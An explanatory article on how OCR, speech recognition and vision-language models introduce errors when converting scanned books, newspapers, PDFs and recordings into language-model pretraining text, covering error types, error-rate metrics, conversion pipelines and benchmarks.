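# Errors introduced when speech, scans and images are converted into pretraining text

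## Where converted text comes from and what can go wrong

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This text is called the pretraining corpus, and a modern one contains trillions of tokens. Most of it comes from web pages, where the words are already stored as characters and a program only has to remove the menus and advertisements. But a large and growing part is converted from sources such as scanned books, newspaper pages, PDFs, recorded lectures and photographs.

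Software has to turn speech, scans and images into text before a language model can train on them. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of a page into characters, and automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts a recording into words. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and generate text, now do much of the OCR and also write descriptions of pictures. All of these programs make conversion errors, which are differences between the text they output and what the page, recording or picture contains. A language model trained on that text has no access to the original, so if the software reads 1912 as 1972, the model trains on 1972.

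### Why builders convert, and how much

The simplest reason to convert other formats into text is that the easy text ran out. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had built earlier datasets from the web pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. By early 2025, its team judged that it had "effectively exhausted" those pages. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how the team then went back to the same archive for PDFs. These make up only about 0.6% of the crawl, but they tend to be long and dense because people put work into reports, manuals and government papers. They yielded more than 3 trillion tokens.

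A PDF stores instructions for drawing glyphs and lines on a page, and it need not record which column comes first. A scanned PDF may contain only pictures of pages, in which case extracting the text requires OCR. Foppiano (2026), of the Common Crawl Foundation, reports in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* that Hugging Face's pipeline sent 368.8 million of its 1.29 billion files, about 29%, to OCR. Foppiano warns against treating such file counts as shares of text. In a collection of 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, about 3% of the documents containing any text held half of all the tokens. The OCR share of the text in Hugging Face's dataset could therefore be well above or well below 29%. PDFs are still a large source of training text, with roughly 4.3 trillion tokens in one current pool of open training data by Foppiano's count.

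*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 805 billion tokens that OCR software read from academic PDFs, or 13.6% of a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens. Developers want such text for its content as well as its quantity. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on another language model, describes converting tens of millions of PDFs because text on medicine, law and other specialist fields is scarce on the open web.

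Books and newspapers are an older source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, including digitised books from before 1929 and a collection of court decisions that covers 40 million pages. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, including some 2 million books from the Internet Archive, and mentions poor OCR as one of the difficulties. This source could still grow, because many public-domain books have not yet been digitised. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) lists the cost of digitising paper and the difficulty of extracting text from PDFs among the obstacles to open datasets.

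Commercial developers publish much less. Baack and colleagues write that little is known about the data behind the most popular models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and most public knowledge of their converted text comes from lawsuits and journalism. The best-documented case is Anthropic's. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a copyright suit that three authors brought against the company, describes how Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF containing page images and machine-readable text. Anthropic selected two different subsets of these books, each a fraction of the whole, removed headers, footers and page numbers, and put the subsets into the training mixes for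 two models. Because the paper is gone, anyone redoing the text with a better recogniser would have to work from the page images.

Recordings supply spoken language, which books mostly lack. Kandpal and colleagues picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed over 1.1 million of their videos, more than 470,000 hours, with OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper. Common Corpus includes transcripts of 2,063,066 YouTube videos, but Langlais and colleagues do not name a recogniser. In April 2024 Cade Metz and colleagues reported in the New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald also ran, that an OpenAI team had transcribed more than one million hours of YouTube and trained GPT-4 on the transcripts. Their sources were unnamed people with knowledge of the work. According to the article, OpenAI replied only that each of its models has its own curated dataset. The article also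 cites five people who said that Google had transcribed YouTube videos for its models. Google answered that it trained on "some YouTube content" under agreements with creators.

At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech comes to about 9 billion words, well under 1% of a corpus of several trillion tokens. PDFs are a larger source of text. Speech may still be more important than its small share of the corpus would imply where a dialect or subject has little written text.

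### The kinds of error

*Revise (2026)*, which presents a method for repairing OCR output, sorts the classic OCR errors by whether they affect characters, word boundaries or column order. The first three examples in the table below come from its list. Its scheme does not include the last three kinds of error in the table. Two of these, invented text and silent normalisation, have become more important as generative models have taken over transcription.

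| Kind of error | In the original | In the converted text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong character | blue | b1ue |
| Split word | greenhouse | green house |
| Joined words | Not able | Notable |
| Wrong reading order | Left column: "The mayor resigned / on Tuesday". Right column: "Wheat prices fell / after the rain" | The mayor resigned Wheat prices fell on Tuesday after the rain |
| Omission | she did not consent | she did consent |
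| Invented text | blank paper below the last line | one more sentence, fluent and on the subject |
| Silent normalisation | the publick good | the public good |

Most wrong characters look like the correct ones. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026), which describes building a database of physical measurements from published papers, lists 1 confused with 7, 3 with 8 and 5 with 6, as well as missing decimal points and minus signs. Such errors matter more in a table of measurements than in a novel, because a lost decimal point makes a value ten or a hundred times too large, and the result still looks like a number. Speech recognisers fail differently because they usually write correctly spelled words, so they might write "fifty" for "fifteen".

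Split and joined words can come from later clean-up as well as from the recogniser. Manoj and colleagues used a clean-up step meant to repair spacing, but it turned "PHYSICAL REVIEW" into "PHYS ICAL REVI EW". Every later stage of their pipeline then worked on the damaged text.

Converted text can have every word correct but in the wrong reading order. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found this error especially in methods that extract the text embedded in a PDF, which often read across the gap between columns. This joins half-sentences from different columns, and the result sometimes makes sense. In the table above, "Tuesday" ends up in a sentence about wheat prices. The nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" is the best-known result of this kind of error.

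Omissions are hard to notice from the converted text alone, and they can be far larger than a dropped "not". Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of any file. In the collection that Foppiano studied, this limit had cut short 23% of the PDFs, and those PDFs held 63% of the text. Foppiano recreated the cut files and ran PyMuPDF, a widely used PDF reader, on them. It opened 98.9% without an error, but 72.4% gave no text. A builder who counted successfully opened files would therefore see almost no problem. Hugging Face's team knew about the limit and went back to the original websites for whole copies, where those still existed.

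Hallucination is output text that has no source on the page or in the recording. Hugging Face's team rated VLMs as the best option for reading order, tables and mathematics, but warned that they can make up names, tables or whole pages in ways that are hard to detect. This strength and weakness are related, because a VLM generates likely text and can keep doing so where the image is faint. Whisper also invents text for some recordings.

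Silent normalisation means replacing old, dialectal or unusual forms with standard modern ones without marking the change. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of OCR on historical documents from Uruguay, found that VLMs corrected spelling, punctuation and capital letters inconsistently, fixing one misspelling and leaving the next. A model trained on the corrected text gets less evidence of how people actually wrote. DocTR, an older kind of recogniser in the same study, did not correct the spelling but made recognition errors of its own.

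All of these errors can also be classified by whether the wrong word is a real word. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) looks up each wrong word in a dictionary suited to the period. It counts a word missing from the dictionary, such as "b1ue", as a non-word error, and a word found there, such as "Notable" for "Not able", as a real-word error. A wrong but well-formed number belongs with the real-word errors. Spelling checks catch only non-word errors.

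### Character and word error rates

To put a number on any of this, somebody has to have a reference transcript, a version of the text that people have checked. A program lines up the converted text with the reference and finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Three kinds of edit count: substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). Dividing by the length of the reference (N) gives the error rate:

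error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) is the number of character edits needed to turn the converted text into the reference, divided by the number of characters in the reference, counting spaces as characters. The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation using words. A CER of 2% means two edits for every hundred characters of the reference.

Suppose a ledger reads "paid 12 dollars", which is 15 characters and 3 words. One recogniser outputs "pa1d 12 dollars" and another outputs "paid 72 dollars". Each output has one wrong character and one wrong word, so both have a CER of 1/15 (6.7%) and a WER of 1/3. But the first error is a typo that any spelling check would flag and most readers would correct without thinking, while the second is a false amount that no spelling check would catch. A third recogniser outputs "spent 12 dollars". Changing "paid" to "spent" takes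 four edits, so the CER rises to 4/15 (27%), even though the amount is still correct.

The two rates can also differ greatly. Reading "greenhouse" as "green house" adds one character, a space, to a ten-character word, so the CER is 10%. The WER is 200%, because one reference word has become two wrong words, which count as one substitution and one insertion. (Either rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on how much extra text the output can contain.) This is why *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* found that word-spacing errors severely lowered word accuracy while character accuracy stayed moderate.

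The score also depends on how evaluators standardise the two texts before counting errors. They often ignore capitals, for instance. If they also modernise the spelling in both texts, "publick" and "public" become the same word, and the score no longer captures silent normalisation. One remedy is to keep the edits and classify them. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of VLMs on editions of ancient Greek, aligns the words by the same edit-counting method and then assigns every mismatch to exactly one category, such as a wrong accent, an omission or surplus text. This takes more work than calculating a single percentage, but it separates errors that the percentage combines.

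### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Error rates leave out something else that ought to matter a good deal for training: whether the errors agree with each other.

A model trained to predict the next token does best on its training objective by matching the frequencies in its corpus. Suppose a hundred documents give the year a certain bridge opened, 1871, and conversion corrupts the year in sixty of them. If the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong years, each wrong year appears six times, and 1871 is still the most common with forty. But if the recogniser reads the final 1 as a 7 in all sixty, 1877 appears sixty times to 1871's forty, and training pushes the model to favour the wrong year.

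If a share *e* of the copies is wrong and the errors spread evenly over *k* different forms, the right version remains the most common as long as 1 − *e* is greater than *e*/*k*. It can therefore withstand an error rate of up to about 91% when there are ten wrong forms, but only up to 50% when there is one. Manoj and colleagues make the same point about databases, where correct values from independent sources outnumber a random error, but a systematic error can become the local majority, after which no purely statistical test can distinguish it from the truth.

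A model can learn a repeated error as a rule. Eighteenth-century printers used a long form of the letter s that looks like an f, so a recogniser with no training on old type may turn "same" into "fame" in book after book. A model could learn that people in the period wrote this way and reproduce the error in text that never went through a recogniser. Scattered errors give it no such pattern to learn. They are more likely to waste some training on noise, and Langlais and colleagues even suggest that OCR errors might help a model cope with typos. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats it as established that models can replicate errors from their training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) found in the main tests on small models that even the largest did not prefer correct answers to a consistent false rule, though it modestly favoured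 them over random errors.

Conversion produces both isolated and repeated errors. A coffee stain or a cough spoils a single passage. A typeface, page layout or accent causes a recogniser to make the same error each time, as do the recogniser's own biases. For example, one VLM in *When Low CER is Not Enough* often replaced unclear Spanish words with English ones. Dataset builders make this worse because they tend to run one program over everything. Kandpal and colleagues used Whisper for all 470,000 hours of audio, and Hugging Face used a single VLM for all the files it sent to OCR. Two documents may therefore contain the same wrong reading only because the same software converted both.

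The argument that correct copies outvote random errors also assumes that a fact appears in the corpus more than once. A famous date appears in thousands of documents, most of them typed on a keyboard, so a few bad scans will hardly affect what a model learns. But a figure from a parish register or a regional crop report may appear only once, in a single scan. If the recogniser misreads it, the corpus has no correct copy to outvote the error, even if the error was random.

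## Converting scanned pages and PDFs

Converting a scanned page takes several programs run in sequence. They prepare the image, find the blocks of text, recognise the characters, put the blocks in order, and remove line-end hyphens, running headers and page numbers. Each program works on the output of the one before, so early mistakes are hard to undo. For example, if the layout software misses a column, the recogniser never receives it.

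Two projects of the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School Library, document these steps in unusual detail. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2026) describes converting 1,473,635 scans of Boston Public Library newspapers dating from 1795 to 1930. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti et al., 2026) describes cleaning the existing Google Books OCR text of 983,004 Harvard Library volumes without going back to the page images. Language models already train on this collection of books, which provides 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training tokens.

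### Preparing the image

Recognisers accept images of limited size, and large images are slow to process, so software usually shrinks the scan. Cargnelutti and colleagues reduced whole pages to 960 pixels to find the text blocks, then cut each block out of the page and reduced it again, to at most 1.5 megapixels for one recogniser and 1 megapixel for the other. They chose these limits to balance accuracy and speed. Shrinking removes detail that small type needs, such as the crossbar that separates an e from a c, which may be one pixel thick.

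Kiessling (2026), in *A Free Lunch?*, adapted PP-OCRv6, a compact recogniser for modern documents, to medieval manuscripts. Raising the height of each line image from 48 to 96 pixels cut the average character error rate on French, Latin and Spanish from 18.4% to 10.1% in the largest version of the recogniser, and from 24.1% to 12.6% in the smallest. Going above 96 pixels brought no further gain in preliminary tests. Print can probably be read at lower resolution than medieval handwriting, and Tesseract 4, a recogniser for modern print, works with lines only 36 pixels high.

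The default settings of PP-OCRv6 had another fault that would have caused missing text. They squeezed every line, however long, to a width of 320 pixels. The recogniser makes one prediction for every eight pixels, so it could output at most 40 characters per line, and many old books and manuscripts have longer lines. Kiessling instead kept each line's proportions when scaling it.

Some errors arise during scanning. Lowry-Duda and colleagues removed 1,981,296 duplicate pages from 180,521 of the Harvard volumes, most of them pages that someone had scanned twice. One memoir went from 692 page scans to 132. Two scans of the same page rarely give identical OCR text, so the software computed a 128-bit fingerprint from each page's character sequences and treated two pages as duplicates if their fingerprints differed by at most six bits. Without this step, a model would train on the same page twice,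 with slightly different errors each time.

### Finding the blocks of text

The average newspaper page in the Boston collection has 56 separate pieces. Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a small object detector to draw boxes around them, using about a thousand pages annotated or corrected by hand. Each box's contents, which they call a crop, are either one uninterrupted run of text with its headline or a single advertisement or picture. The detector found 83,147,041 crops.

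On 153 test pages, the detector found 91% of the annotated boxes, and 93% of the boxes it drew were correct. When it misses a box, the text inside is left out of the converted page. The test pages had only about 20 boxes each, far fewer than the average page in the collection, so they may have been easier to process. However, the boxes cover 89% of the average page, and blank margins seem to account for most of the rest, so the detector is unlikely to have missed large areas of print.

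A box drawn around text that spans two columns can mix their lines together, and one that is slightly too narrow cuts the first letters off every line. Kiessling notes that errors in finding the lines often cause a significant share of recognition errors in historical documents.

### Recognising the characters

Tesseract, the best-known open-source OCR engine, reads one line at a time. Its neural network moves along the image of the line and estimates which character is in each narrow slice. A final step merges neighbouring slices that belong to the same letter. The engine makes only limited use of which sentences are likely, so its output follows the printed marks closely and is poor where the print is poor.

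A VLM generates a transcription token by token, basing each token on the image and the text it has generated so far. It can therefore use its knowledge of the language to fill in damaged passages. Cargnelutti and colleagues show a worn advertisement for storage rooms that Tesseract transcribed as "Ste age Revs s may he found on". The VLM dots.ocr correctly produced "Storage-Rooms may be found on", filling in letters that were missing from the scan. The same mechanism can produce fluent text that was never on the page, and a surname or a price is much harder to infer from context than a common phrase.

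VLMs also produce repetition loops, outputting the same word or phrase over and over. Once a phrase has appeared several times in the output, another repetition becomes more likely, and the model may continue until it reaches its length limit. The transcription then omits the rest of the page. Cargnelutti and colleagues deleted such loops afterwards, which is fairly easy because the repetition is conspicuous, but deleting a loop does not recover the missing text.

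Loops also distort error rates. Suppose a recogniser converts 99 pages with a CER of 1% each. On the hundredth page, which has 2,000 characters, it adds 14,000 characters of repetition. That page's CER is 700%, which raises the average over all hundred pages to 8%, while the median stays at 1%. Cargnelutti and colleagues cite earlier work on nineteenth-century newspapers in which this happened when a VLM processed large regions of text whole.

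This is one reason they cut the pages into crops before recognition. In their initial tests, VLMs gave promising results on full pages but were much less accurate on dense ones. A page in this collection has about 11,000 tokens, compared with roughly 630 for a page of the Harvard books and about 200 for the average crop. Cropping also limits the damage from a loop to a single crop.

Cropping does not always help. *CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested recognisers on historical documents in many languages and scored them by similarity to a reference transcript, with 100% for a perfect match. On printed pages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.9% when given the whole page. Microsoft's Azure OCR, which finds boxes of text and then reads them, scored 71.9%. When Azure found the boxes and Gemini read them one by one, the score fell to 52.6%. Azure's own score also depended on its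 boxes, so missed boxes cannot explain why the combination did worse than Azure alone. Gemini probably lost accuracy because it had to read small pieces without their surroundings. The Boston crops are whole runs of text, which may be why cropping worked better there, but neither project compared different crop sizes.

The same test gives a rough comparison of the two approaches' accuracy. Gemini scored nine points higher than Azure, but the best open VLMs specialised in OCR scored between about 70% and 73%, no better than Azure overall. A VLM with only 3 billion parameters, which Semnani and colleagues had trained on historical pages, scored highest at 82.3% and cost less than a fifteenth as much as Gemini. The test used only 30 pages per language and document type, and newer models have since replaced all the commercial ones it included.

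Kiessling's results also suggest that training on similar material matters more than model size. After such training, a version of PP-OCRv6 with 16 million parameters had an average CER of 6.7% on medieval French, Latin and Spanish. Medusa, a recogniser built on a VLM with 9 billion parameters, averaged 9.3%. Medusa's developers had reported 8.0%, which Kiessling could not reproduce, but even that is higher than the small model's error rate. Medusa did better on Occitan and Czech, for which it had far more training data.

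Tesseract has the clear advantage of recording each word's position on the page. Libraries need these coordinates to highlight search results on the scan, and Cargnelutti and colleagues ran Tesseract on every crop partly for this reason. The coordinates are useful for checking training data too, because they make it easy to find a suspicious word on the page. Tesseract also rarely makes up whole words or sentences. But in the Boston tests, traditional engines often failed to separate columns or to read large decorative type.

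### Putting the blocks in order

After recognition, the software has 56 pieces of text per page and has to put them in order. Cargnelutti and colleagues used a fairly simple method. It groups narrow crops into columns by horizontal position, assigns each wide crop to one of the columns it overlaps, then goes through the columns from left to right and each column from top to bottom.

They checked the result on 723 pages. On the average page, the method put 72% of the crops in exactly the right position. This measure is harsh because one misplaced crop near the top can shift all the later ones by a place. They also report Kendall's τ, which is the share of crop pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was 0.92 or 0.96, depending on how they weighted the pages, so 96% to 98% of pairs were in the right order. People had made the reference sequences by correcting the output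 of an earlier version of the same method, which may have slightly favoured the method in the comparison.

The harm from a wrong reading order depends on which pieces are misplaced. Placing an auction notice before a shipping report instead of after it does little harm to a language model's training, but placing three advertisements between the two halves of an article trains the model on a false continuation. A method that orders one page at a time also cannot join articles that continue on another page. Because the lines inside each crop stay together, ordering errors do not produce the spliced half-sentences that come from reading straight across two columns.

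### Removing traces of the printed page

Typesetters hyphenate words at the ends of lines to keep the margin straight. If software joins the lines with a space, "information" can become "informa- tion". If it deletes every hyphen at a line end, "mother-in-law" can become "mother-inlaw".

Lowry-Duda and colleagues' software considered three versions of each case: joining the fragments, keeping the hyphen, and keeping the hyphen with a space after it. It chose the most probable version based on counts of short character sequences in the book itself and in a sample of up to 30 books in the same language. The book's own counts help with names and technical terms. The software removed the hyphen in about 89% of cases, or 2.3 billion times. If its choices were correct, a rule that deleted every hyphen would have been wrong in the other 11%, or close to 290 million places. The software did poorly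 on at least some technical text.

Once page breaks are removed, a running header can land in the middle of a sentence that continues onto the next page, as in "the ship left HISTORY OF THE COLONY 47 harbour at dawn". To remove headers and footers, the software checked the top and bottom five lines of each page and deleted a line if at least three nearly identical ones appeared within five pages. This removed 272.6 million lines. The rule can also delete real text that repeats near the edge of the page, and it was less accurate for vertically written languages, where OCR engines put headers in less predictable places.

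For page numbers, Lowry-Duda and colleagues used an even simpler rule. It deleted any line near the top or bottom of a page that had no more than eight characters, with at least one digit and at most one non-digit. This removed 433.7 million lines, a little over one per page, which is about what one would expect. But the rule would also delete other short numbers in those positions, such as a line consisting only of "1871." *The American Ready Reckoner*, a book with a multiplication table on almost every page, lost 8.7 lines per page because the OCR text had put each table cell on its own line. About 13,000 books lost three or more lines per page.

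In the totals, these deletions look like an improvement, and for most novels and histories they probably are. They mainly damage books full of figures. Lowry-Duda and colleagues left the original OCR text available.

### What the newspaper pages yielded and cost

Cargnelutti and colleagues ran both Tesseract and dots.mocr, a newer, 3-billion-parameter version of dots.ocr, on the same crops, so their counts for the two can be compared directly.

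| Measure | Tesseract | dots.mocr |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.7 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Characters | 50.1 billion | 57.4 billion |
| Crops with any text | 81.1 million | 83.0 million |
| Average words per crop | 106.4 | 115.3 |
| Average different words per crop | 68.8 | 64.3 |
| Average minutes per 200 newspaper issues | 16.5 | 28.6 |

The VLM produced 11% more tokens than Tesseract, but this does not prove that its text is better. The extra tokens could be real words that Tesseract missed, or invented text, formatting marks and leftover repetition. Errors can also raise a token count, because a garbled word usually breaks into more tokens than a correct one. This may be why Tesseract's text has slightly fewer characters per token.

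The word counts are better evidence. Tesseract found fewer words but more distinct ones, which Cargnelutti and colleagues attribute to misreadings that create nonexistent words. This is plausible and fits the storage advertisement, but repeated text in the VLM's output would shift the counts in the same direction. They chose dots.mocr after looking at samples, and their comparison includes no character error rate for either engine. The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim of "greater accuracy than costly commercial solutions" in Digital Commonwealth's library announcement, *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released*.

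The argument on cost is much stronger. Cargnelutti and colleagues estimate that generating 16 billion tokens with the most capable commercial models would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000, at $15 to $50 per million tokens. They ran everything on their own machine with eight graphics processors, which took roughly 1,650 hours, and estimate that renting a similar machine for that time would have cost about $25,000. That is around $17 per thousand pages and covers finding the crops, running both recognisers, and sorting and labelling the results. The VLM accounted for about a third of the processing time.

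### The FineBooks benchmark

FineBooks, a collaboration between Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, supplies the kind of error rates that the newspaper project lacks, but for books. It aims to find out whether open OCR models are now good enough to convert public-domain books again on a large scale. Its *BHL OCR Leaderboard* tests models on 2,165 pages from six natural-history volumes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, in English, German, French and Latin. Experts had transcribed the pages years earlier for a European digitisation programme.

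*FineBooks* (Majstorovic and van Strien, August 2026) reports results for 14 models with open licences. The best, dots.mocr, had a reading accuracy of 97.6%, or roughly 24 character errors per thousand, which is nearly 50 on a page of 2,000 characters. Several others came close. The cost ranged from a few cents to a few dollars per thousand pages. These costs are not directly comparable with the newspaper project's $17, because book pages contain far less text than newspaper pages.

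"Reading accuracy" is the more lenient of two scores. It doesn't penalise a model for changing the old long s to an ordinary s, while the diplomatic score counts the change as an error. Majstorovic and van Strien conclude that the models are generally good enough to improve training corpora such as the Common Pile, but not good enough for scholarly transcription, because they often modernise old letters. Their conclusion about training corpora is a reasonable judgement, but the benchmark tests only transcription.

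The leaderboard also scores nearly empty pages separately. Some models that transcribe full pages well produce large amounts of invented text on these pages. Old books have many of them, and a test that left them out would make those models look more reliable than they are.

The ranking is uncertain because the benchmark has, in effect, only six independent samples, one for each volume. To calculate the confidence intervals, FineBooks repeatedly draws six volumes at random from the six, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores each time. Drawing individual pages would have given much narrower but misleading intervals, because pages from the same book share a typeface, a printer and often a scanning session. Where the intervals for two models overlap, FineBooks treats the difference between them as noise. The benchmark has no Fraktur (the blackletter type common in older German books),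 handwriting, non-Latin scripts or newspapers. For the material it does cover, the case for converting again looks good, and FineBooks plans to do this for about 200,000 items from the Biodiversity Heritage Library.

### Embedded text or OCR

Many PDFs are born-digital, meaning that a word processor or typesetting program created them and stored their characters in the file, so software can extract the text directly. *CCpdf* (2023), which describes an earlier corpus of PDFs from the web, used direct extraction for all born-digital files and ran Tesseract on the others. It rated direct extraction above any OCR engine because extraction copies the real content and adds no recognition errors. Tesseract also required the language of each document to be set in advance. The project guessed the language from the web address, and a wrong guess could cause Tesseract to drop the accents from a Polish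 document.

Extracting a PDF's embedded text gets the characters right but may not keep the columns in order. *olmOCR* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), presents a VLM trained to look at the page image and write out the text in its natural reading order, even for born-digital files. The order usually improves, but the VLM can misread characters that were already correct in the file. olmOCR reduces this risk by giving the VLM some of the embedded text along with the image. Its successor, *olmOCR 2* (2025), trains the VLM with unit tests, which are small pass-or-fail checks on the converted page.

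Running a VLM on every page of a web-scale collection takes a lot of compute, so Hugging Face used one on only some of the files for its PDF dataset. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an Italian language model trained partly on this dataset, describes how a small classifier sorts the files. Files with usable embedded text go to Docling, an open-source document converter that extracts it, and files that contain only page images go to the VLM RolmOCR. If the classifier is wrong, a clean file can go through unnecessary OCR, or a scan can go to a program that finds little or no text in it.

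Scans that already contain text are the hardest files to route. Scanning software often runs OCR and stores the result as an invisible layer behind the page image, so that people can search the document. The PDFs that Anthropic made from its purchased books had machine-readable text of this kind. A program that only checks whether a file contains text will classify such a scan as a born-digital document. If the program extracts the hidden layer, the corpus receives the original OCR output, possibly from twenty years ago, even though a better recogniser could still read the page image.

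## Fluent text that is not on the page

When a word on a page is damaged, two kinds of evidence remain: the surviving marks and the surrounding text. A VLM uses both whenever it predicts a token. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, shows roughly how they trade off:

P(word | image, context) ∝ P(image | word) × P(word | context)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(image | word) measures how well the marks fit a candidate word, and P(word | context) measures how likely that word is from the context alone. A VLM learns only the combined prediction, so it does not calculate these two terms separately, but the rule explains much of what it gets right and wrong.

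Suppose a page mentions a man called Perera, but the model's training makes the surname Pereira twenty times as likely as Perera in that sentence. If the print is clear, the marks might fit Perera a thousand times better, so Perera is more likely overall, by 1,000 to 20. If the name is smudged and the marks fit Perera only three times better, Pereira is more likely, by 20 to 3. If a stain covers the name completely, the marks provide no evidence for either name, and the output depends only on what the model has learned about language.

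Filling gaps with a model's predictions produces fewer errors than relying on the marks on the page alone, provided the predictions suit the document. But the remaining errors are biased. A smudged "Perera" becomes "Pereira" far more often than the reverse. Because these errors are systematic, a larger corpus does not average them out.

### Unreadable and empty regions

*When Low CER is Not Enough* tested 13 VLMs and four traditional OCR systems on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. The archive is mostly typewritten reports, and the microfilm scans are pure black and white with heavy noise. For models that accepted free instructions, the prompt prohibited inventing missing text and required "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable.

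The VLMs still tended to write plausible words where nothing was readable. Different models wrote different words for the same region, which suggests the words came from their language training. Any surviving trace of the real letters should have made their answers more alike. Some VLMs also added people to lists of names, even where the list was clear. In an archive used to investigate human rights abuses, that could falsely show that someone was named in a police file.

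A blank page is the extreme case because it has no words to transcribe. FineBooks found that models diverge most on sparse and blank pages. The line image limits how much text a traditional recogniser can output, whereas a VLM can continue until it produces a stop token or reaches its length limit.

Blank pages are also hard to score, because the character error rate (CER) is divided by the length of the reference transcript, which is zero for a blank page. FineBooks avoids this by pooling the edits from all pages and dividing by the total length of the references. If a model has a CER of 2% on 95 full pages of 2,000 characters each and invents 500 characters on each of five blank pages, its pooled CER is 3.3%, compared with 2% if the blank pages are left out.

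*OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a bug in the data-loading software for olmOCR 2, a VLM from Ai2, excluded blank pages from training. The model then invented text when given a blank page. Its developers fixed the bug and retrained it, but its benchmark scores stayed the same, so the scores would not have revealed the problem.

### Legible words that come out changed

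In the Uruguayan study, VLMs also replaced the names of some people and countries with others, mostly where the print was clearly legible. By the reasoning above, clear print should have outweighed the model's predictions. However, the researchers found these errors by reading through the transcriptions and did not report how often they occurred.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change legible words. They altered some of the words in passages of ordinary web text, so that "standard" might become "sdanartd", and rendered the passages as clean page images. A system that outputs "standard" instead of the correct transcription, "sdanartd", has rewritten the page. They tested 15 systems on 500 English pages of about 600 words, with about 44 scrambled words on each.

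olmOCR 2 got 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, and in 59% of those errors it had restored the original word. It therefore rewrote about 3% of the scrambled words, or a little over one per page. (Lee and colleagues describe the 59% as a share of all the altered words, but their own error rates rule this out.) Tesseract got 0.7% wrong and restored none. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which is a VLM, got 0.6% wrong and also restored none, so rewriting is not an unavoidable property of VLMs.

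The scrambled words also disrupted the text around them. olmOCR 2's error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.42% to 3.76%. Unaltered words far outnumber scrambled ones, so this increase adds about 19 errors per page, compared with about two errors in the scrambled words. The count includes dropped words as well as wrong ones. Few modern pages have this many misspellings, but a page in old or dialectal spelling may affect a model similarly.

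To find out what triggers rewriting, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and prompted Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general-purpose VLM from Alibaba, to transcribe only that word. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of cases when its letters were scrambled, in 6.0% when look-alike letters had replaced them, and never when random letters had replaced them, presumably because no real word was close enough. Among scrambled words, it restored those of four to six letters most often, at 8% to 10%, and none of eight letters or more.

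In its early and late layers, the model gave more weight to the part of the image containing the scrambled word than to the same spot on the unaltered page, so it had not simply overlooked the odd spellings. Of the 20 rewrites in this analysis, 19 came from the quarter of cases in which scrambling had changed the model's internal representation of the word least. That is a small number of errors from a single model, but it fits the idea that a VLM rewrites a scrambled word when it still recognises the original.

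*Reading or Guessing?* used a harsher version of the test on Ancient Greek and Arabic. It compared five VLMs with two traditional recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, the latter trained on similar editions. In the most severe condition, the researchers shuffled the letters of each sentence across its words. The VLMs' median character error rate rose by 10.6 to 42.5 percentage points, while the traditional recognisers' rose by 2.5 to 6.1. Shuffling only the order of the words had almost no effect, with a largest increase of 1.7 points. The VLMs therefore seem to rely much more on which letter sequences form words than on which words follow each other.

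This result does not show that the VLMs were repairing the text. Shuffling letters rarely leaves a recognisable word to restore, and Lee and colleagues found no rewriting of random strings. The Greek and Arabic models may have done badly because what they had learned about spelling no longer helped. Either way, their accuracy on normal text depends partly on how predictable the text is, so it is a poor guide to their accuracy on unusual names, codes or dialect spellings.

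### How much a word depends on the image

The same study measured directly whether an output token came from the page. For each token *t* that a VLM had produced, the researchers ran the model again without the image and compared the two probabilities:

gain(*t*) = log P(*t* | image, prompt) − log P(*t* | prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the text the model has already produced. With natural logarithms, a token whose probability is 0.9 with the image and 0.3 without it has a gain of 1.1. If its probability without the image is already 0.85, the gain is only 0.06, and the model would probably have written it anyway.

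In Greek, olmOCR 2's wrong whole words had a median gain of 0.17, meaning the image typically made them only about 1.2 times as likely. Its errors in accents and similar marks had a median gain of 1.40, or about four times as likely. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the median gain was higher for wrong words (1.97) than for accents (1.30). Its wrong words depended heavily on the image, which suggests that it was misreading text more than inventing it. In Arabic, wrong words had the lower median gain in all three models that the researchers could test this way.

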